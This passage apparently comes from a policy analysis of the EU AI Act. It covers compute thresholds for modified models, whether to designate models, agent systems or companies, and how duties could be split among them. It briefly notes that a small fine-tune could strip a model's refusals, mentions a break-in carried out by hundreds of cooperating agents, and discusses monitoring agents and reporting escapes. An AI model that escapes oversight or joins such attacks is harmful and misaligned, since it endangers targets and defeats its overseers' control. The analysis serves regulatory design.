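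1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain the model becomes a provider. Because the original is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on all the Article 55 duties. A company that uses 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP normally has none of these duties.

The result changes if the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it. The guidelines then use a third of the systemic-risk threshold:

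10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Retraining with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is now over the limit, so the company becomes a provider because it knows less about the model.

The limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so its limit, a third of that, is about 1.5 × 10^26. Someone could modify a model trained with that much compute using 10^26 FLOP, ten times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class, and stay below the limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

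Dangerous changes can be much smaller. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens, which might be enough to remove many of its refusals, takes:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

The limit is more than 600,000 times that amount. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change had significantly increased the systemic risk. It would then have to find whoever made the change, and holding the original provider responsible may be easier. One reason the guidelines give for the limit is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

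### Model, family, agent system or company?

The Act designates models, but it is not always clear where a model ends. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary between models and systems ambiguous. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and treating the interface and other added components as part of the system.

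Under that definition, the system includes the software that lets an agent use tools or message other agents. More than 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in, so the danger came partly from how OpenAI had set them up. Sun and colleagues describe a comparable Chinese case, in which a court blamed the developers of the AlienChat app for obscene content, rather than the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn it out.

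A designation could therefore name the complete agent system. But if the Commission designated only Locksmith's agent product, the provider could easily connect the same weights to different software and sell that instead. Designating the model avoids this problem, as long as the testers give the model the best available tools.

The Commission could also designate a model family, meaning everything a company builds on one pre-training run. This is close to how the guidelines already define a single model, and it would stop a provider from avoiding the extra duties by releasing a lightly retrained version. But it might also cover weak versions that don't need those duties, and it would not cover a model from the next pre-training run, even if that model were more dangerous.

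*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies rather than models, because the frontier moves so fast that any list of models soon goes out of date. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and thresholds set before they arrived also missed some that were plainly at the frontier. The AI Act counts this later training towards its compute threshold, which answers part of the objection. But if future models keep learning while people use them, there may be no finished model to designate.

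Company-based rules would also close much of the gap for internal models. A law could cover every company that sells a general-purpose model in the Union and spends more than €1 billion a year on developing AI. It could require the company to protect all its weights, monitor its agents and report escapes, whether or not it sells the model concerned. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to monitor every agent would address this problem better than a list of designated models.

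The main objection is that a company's size is a poor measure of danger. A firm with a €50 million budget could retrain an open model for cyberattacks and stay below the spending threshold, while a much larger firm with only ordinary models would be subject to the full duties. Rules for one company also cannot control weights that others have downloaded. Supervising everything a large laboratory does would also take many people, and the AI Office has only around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

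*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports the model-based approach and describes compute thresholds as simple and clean, though imprecise. Simplicity helps in court, as the gatekeeper cases show. However, the paper reported in February 2025 that no known model had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included two that had.

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves more scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A company's spending is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether its models can attack a hospital. Tests of a model's capabilities measure the danger more directly, but they take weeks. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for its main duties.

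The EU could also attach different duties to different things:

| Duty | Attached to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and staged access | The model and its later versions from the same pre-training run | The weights carry the dangerous capability |
| Limits on tools and on the number of agents | The agent system | The set-up can add to the danger |
| Security, monitoring and incident reports | The company | These must also cover unreleased models |
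| Continuity and notice | The service that customers use | Hospitals depend on the service, whichever model runs it |

Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act to apply model duties to a company as a whole. They would also have to narrow the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8), because otherwise a duty to monitor agents during tests would have little effect.
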